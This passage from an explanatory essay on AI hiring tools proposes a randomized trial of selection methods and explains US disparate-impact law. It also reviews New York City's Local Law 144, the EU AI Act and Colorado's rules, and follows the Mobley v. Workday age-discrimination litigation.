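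A system should be compared with the process it would replace. An employer, or more realistically a vendor, could randomly assign applicants to one of four selection methods: the existing recruiters, the model, a simple published rule or a lottery among the qualified. Assessors who didn't know which method had chosen whom would then grade work samples from those selected and from a random subset of those rejected. The trial should also record costs, errors in each group and how many mistakes people got corrected.

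The model's ranking would be hard to defend if it barely beat the lottery. If it clearly beat the recruiters in every group, the critics' first five flaws would be a weak reason to keep the recruiters. No trial can settle whether a rejected applicant is owed a reason. Still, the burden of proof that Wang and colleagues want would at least make the companies that sell these systems pay for the trial, which seems right, since they also hold the data.

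### Unequal outcomes and the right target

American employment law can require an employer to defend its target, but only after someone has shown unequal outcomes. The Supreme Court set out the approach in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into the Civil Rights Act. It has three steps:

1. Applicants show that a selection method has a disparate impact, meaning that it rejects a protected group at a markedly higher rate. Under a common rule of thumb, the warning sign is a selection rate below four-fifths of the best-treated group's.
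2. The employer has to show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. Applicants can still win if the employer refused to adopt an equally good method with a smaller impact.

In the earlier example, combining an interview with a reasoning test would fail the four-fifths rule whatever weights the centre chose. Even with the interview alone, the acceptance rate was 6.5% for minority applicants and 10% for majority applicants, a ratio of 0.65. The centre would then have to show that its scores relate to the job.

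Courts have sometimes looked closely at the label at that step. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its tests by showing that they correlated with supervisors' rankings of employees. The Supreme Court was not satisfied, partly because the supervisors had used an "extremely vague" standard, so nobody could tell what they had been judging. A company that trained a model on supervisors' scores could face the same objection.

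Disparate-impact law does not require an employer to justify a selection method that produces equal results across groups, even an arbitrary one such as choosing applicants by the typeface of their résumés. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that private companies are often free to make bad or arbitrary decisions. Federal enforcement has also weakened, because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though applicants can still sue.

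### Newer rules and their effects

| Rule | Unequal outcomes | The target itself | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate-impact law | Tested when applicants sue | Employer must defend it if outcomes are unequal | In force |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly audit by sex and race | Nothing required | In force |
| EU AI Act | Developers must look for bias in the data | Developers must document it | Hiring from 2 December 2027, medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
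| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No audit required | No justification required | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces a hiring decision. Employers must have an independent auditor divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. They must also publish a summary and notify applicants. No particular ratio counts as failing, and the audit doesn't cover age or disability. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

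An audit that pools jobs can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for each of two jobs, and a tool advances 30 women and 10 men for the first job, then 10 women and 30 men for the second. The combined rate is 20% for both sexes. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes Stanford research which found that a tool can pass an aggregate audit and still systematically screen people out.

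Few employers seem to comply. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. In a December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement, New York State's comptroller found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one problem. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department. Neither study measured whether the law had changed who gets hired.

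The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the objective directly. Developers of high-risk systems must state in their technical file "what the system is designed to optimise for", the reasons for the main design choices, and their assumptions about what their data measure. The developer of the health-cost algorithm would have had to record that the algorithm used cost as a measure of need. But the file is for regulators, so patients and applicants would not normally see it, and having to document a poor target does not oblige the developer to replace it.

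These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to the dates in the table (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). There is therefore no evidence yet of how companies comply or what difference compliance makes. The European Commission may also limit the Act where other laws, such as those on medical devices, already contain equivalent rules for AI.

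Colorado has moved away from regulating outcomes. Its 2024 law would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state replaced the law in May. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, notes that the new law drops both requirements in favour of disclosure. Organisations must tell people before using automated tools for important decisions, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days and provide human review (Bright Defense, *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, 2026). This should help people correct factual errors, but it does little about a target that is wrong for everyone. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warned that a challenge by the AI company x.AI might delay the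 new law's start date.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched American case, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform without getting one. Workday does not hire on its customers' behalf, but in July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as an employer's "agent" (Law and the Workplace, 2025).

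One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Workday said that the tool does not predict success in a role. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that it was enough, at that stage, for Mobley to have plausibly alleged that the software played a part in the decision. The order let people over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Sellers reports that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability.

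In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It also says applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

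That last comparison is weak evidence for either side. Most applications fail everywhere, so a difference would show up only in the success rates of older and younger applicants with and without the feature. Calculating those rates requires recording applicants' ages.

The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and can rule on them without deciding whether matching a résumé to a job posting is a good measure of who can do the job. If the age claim reaches that question, Workday may face an easier test than the one in *Griggs*, because federal age law lets a defendant rely on any reasonable factor other than age.
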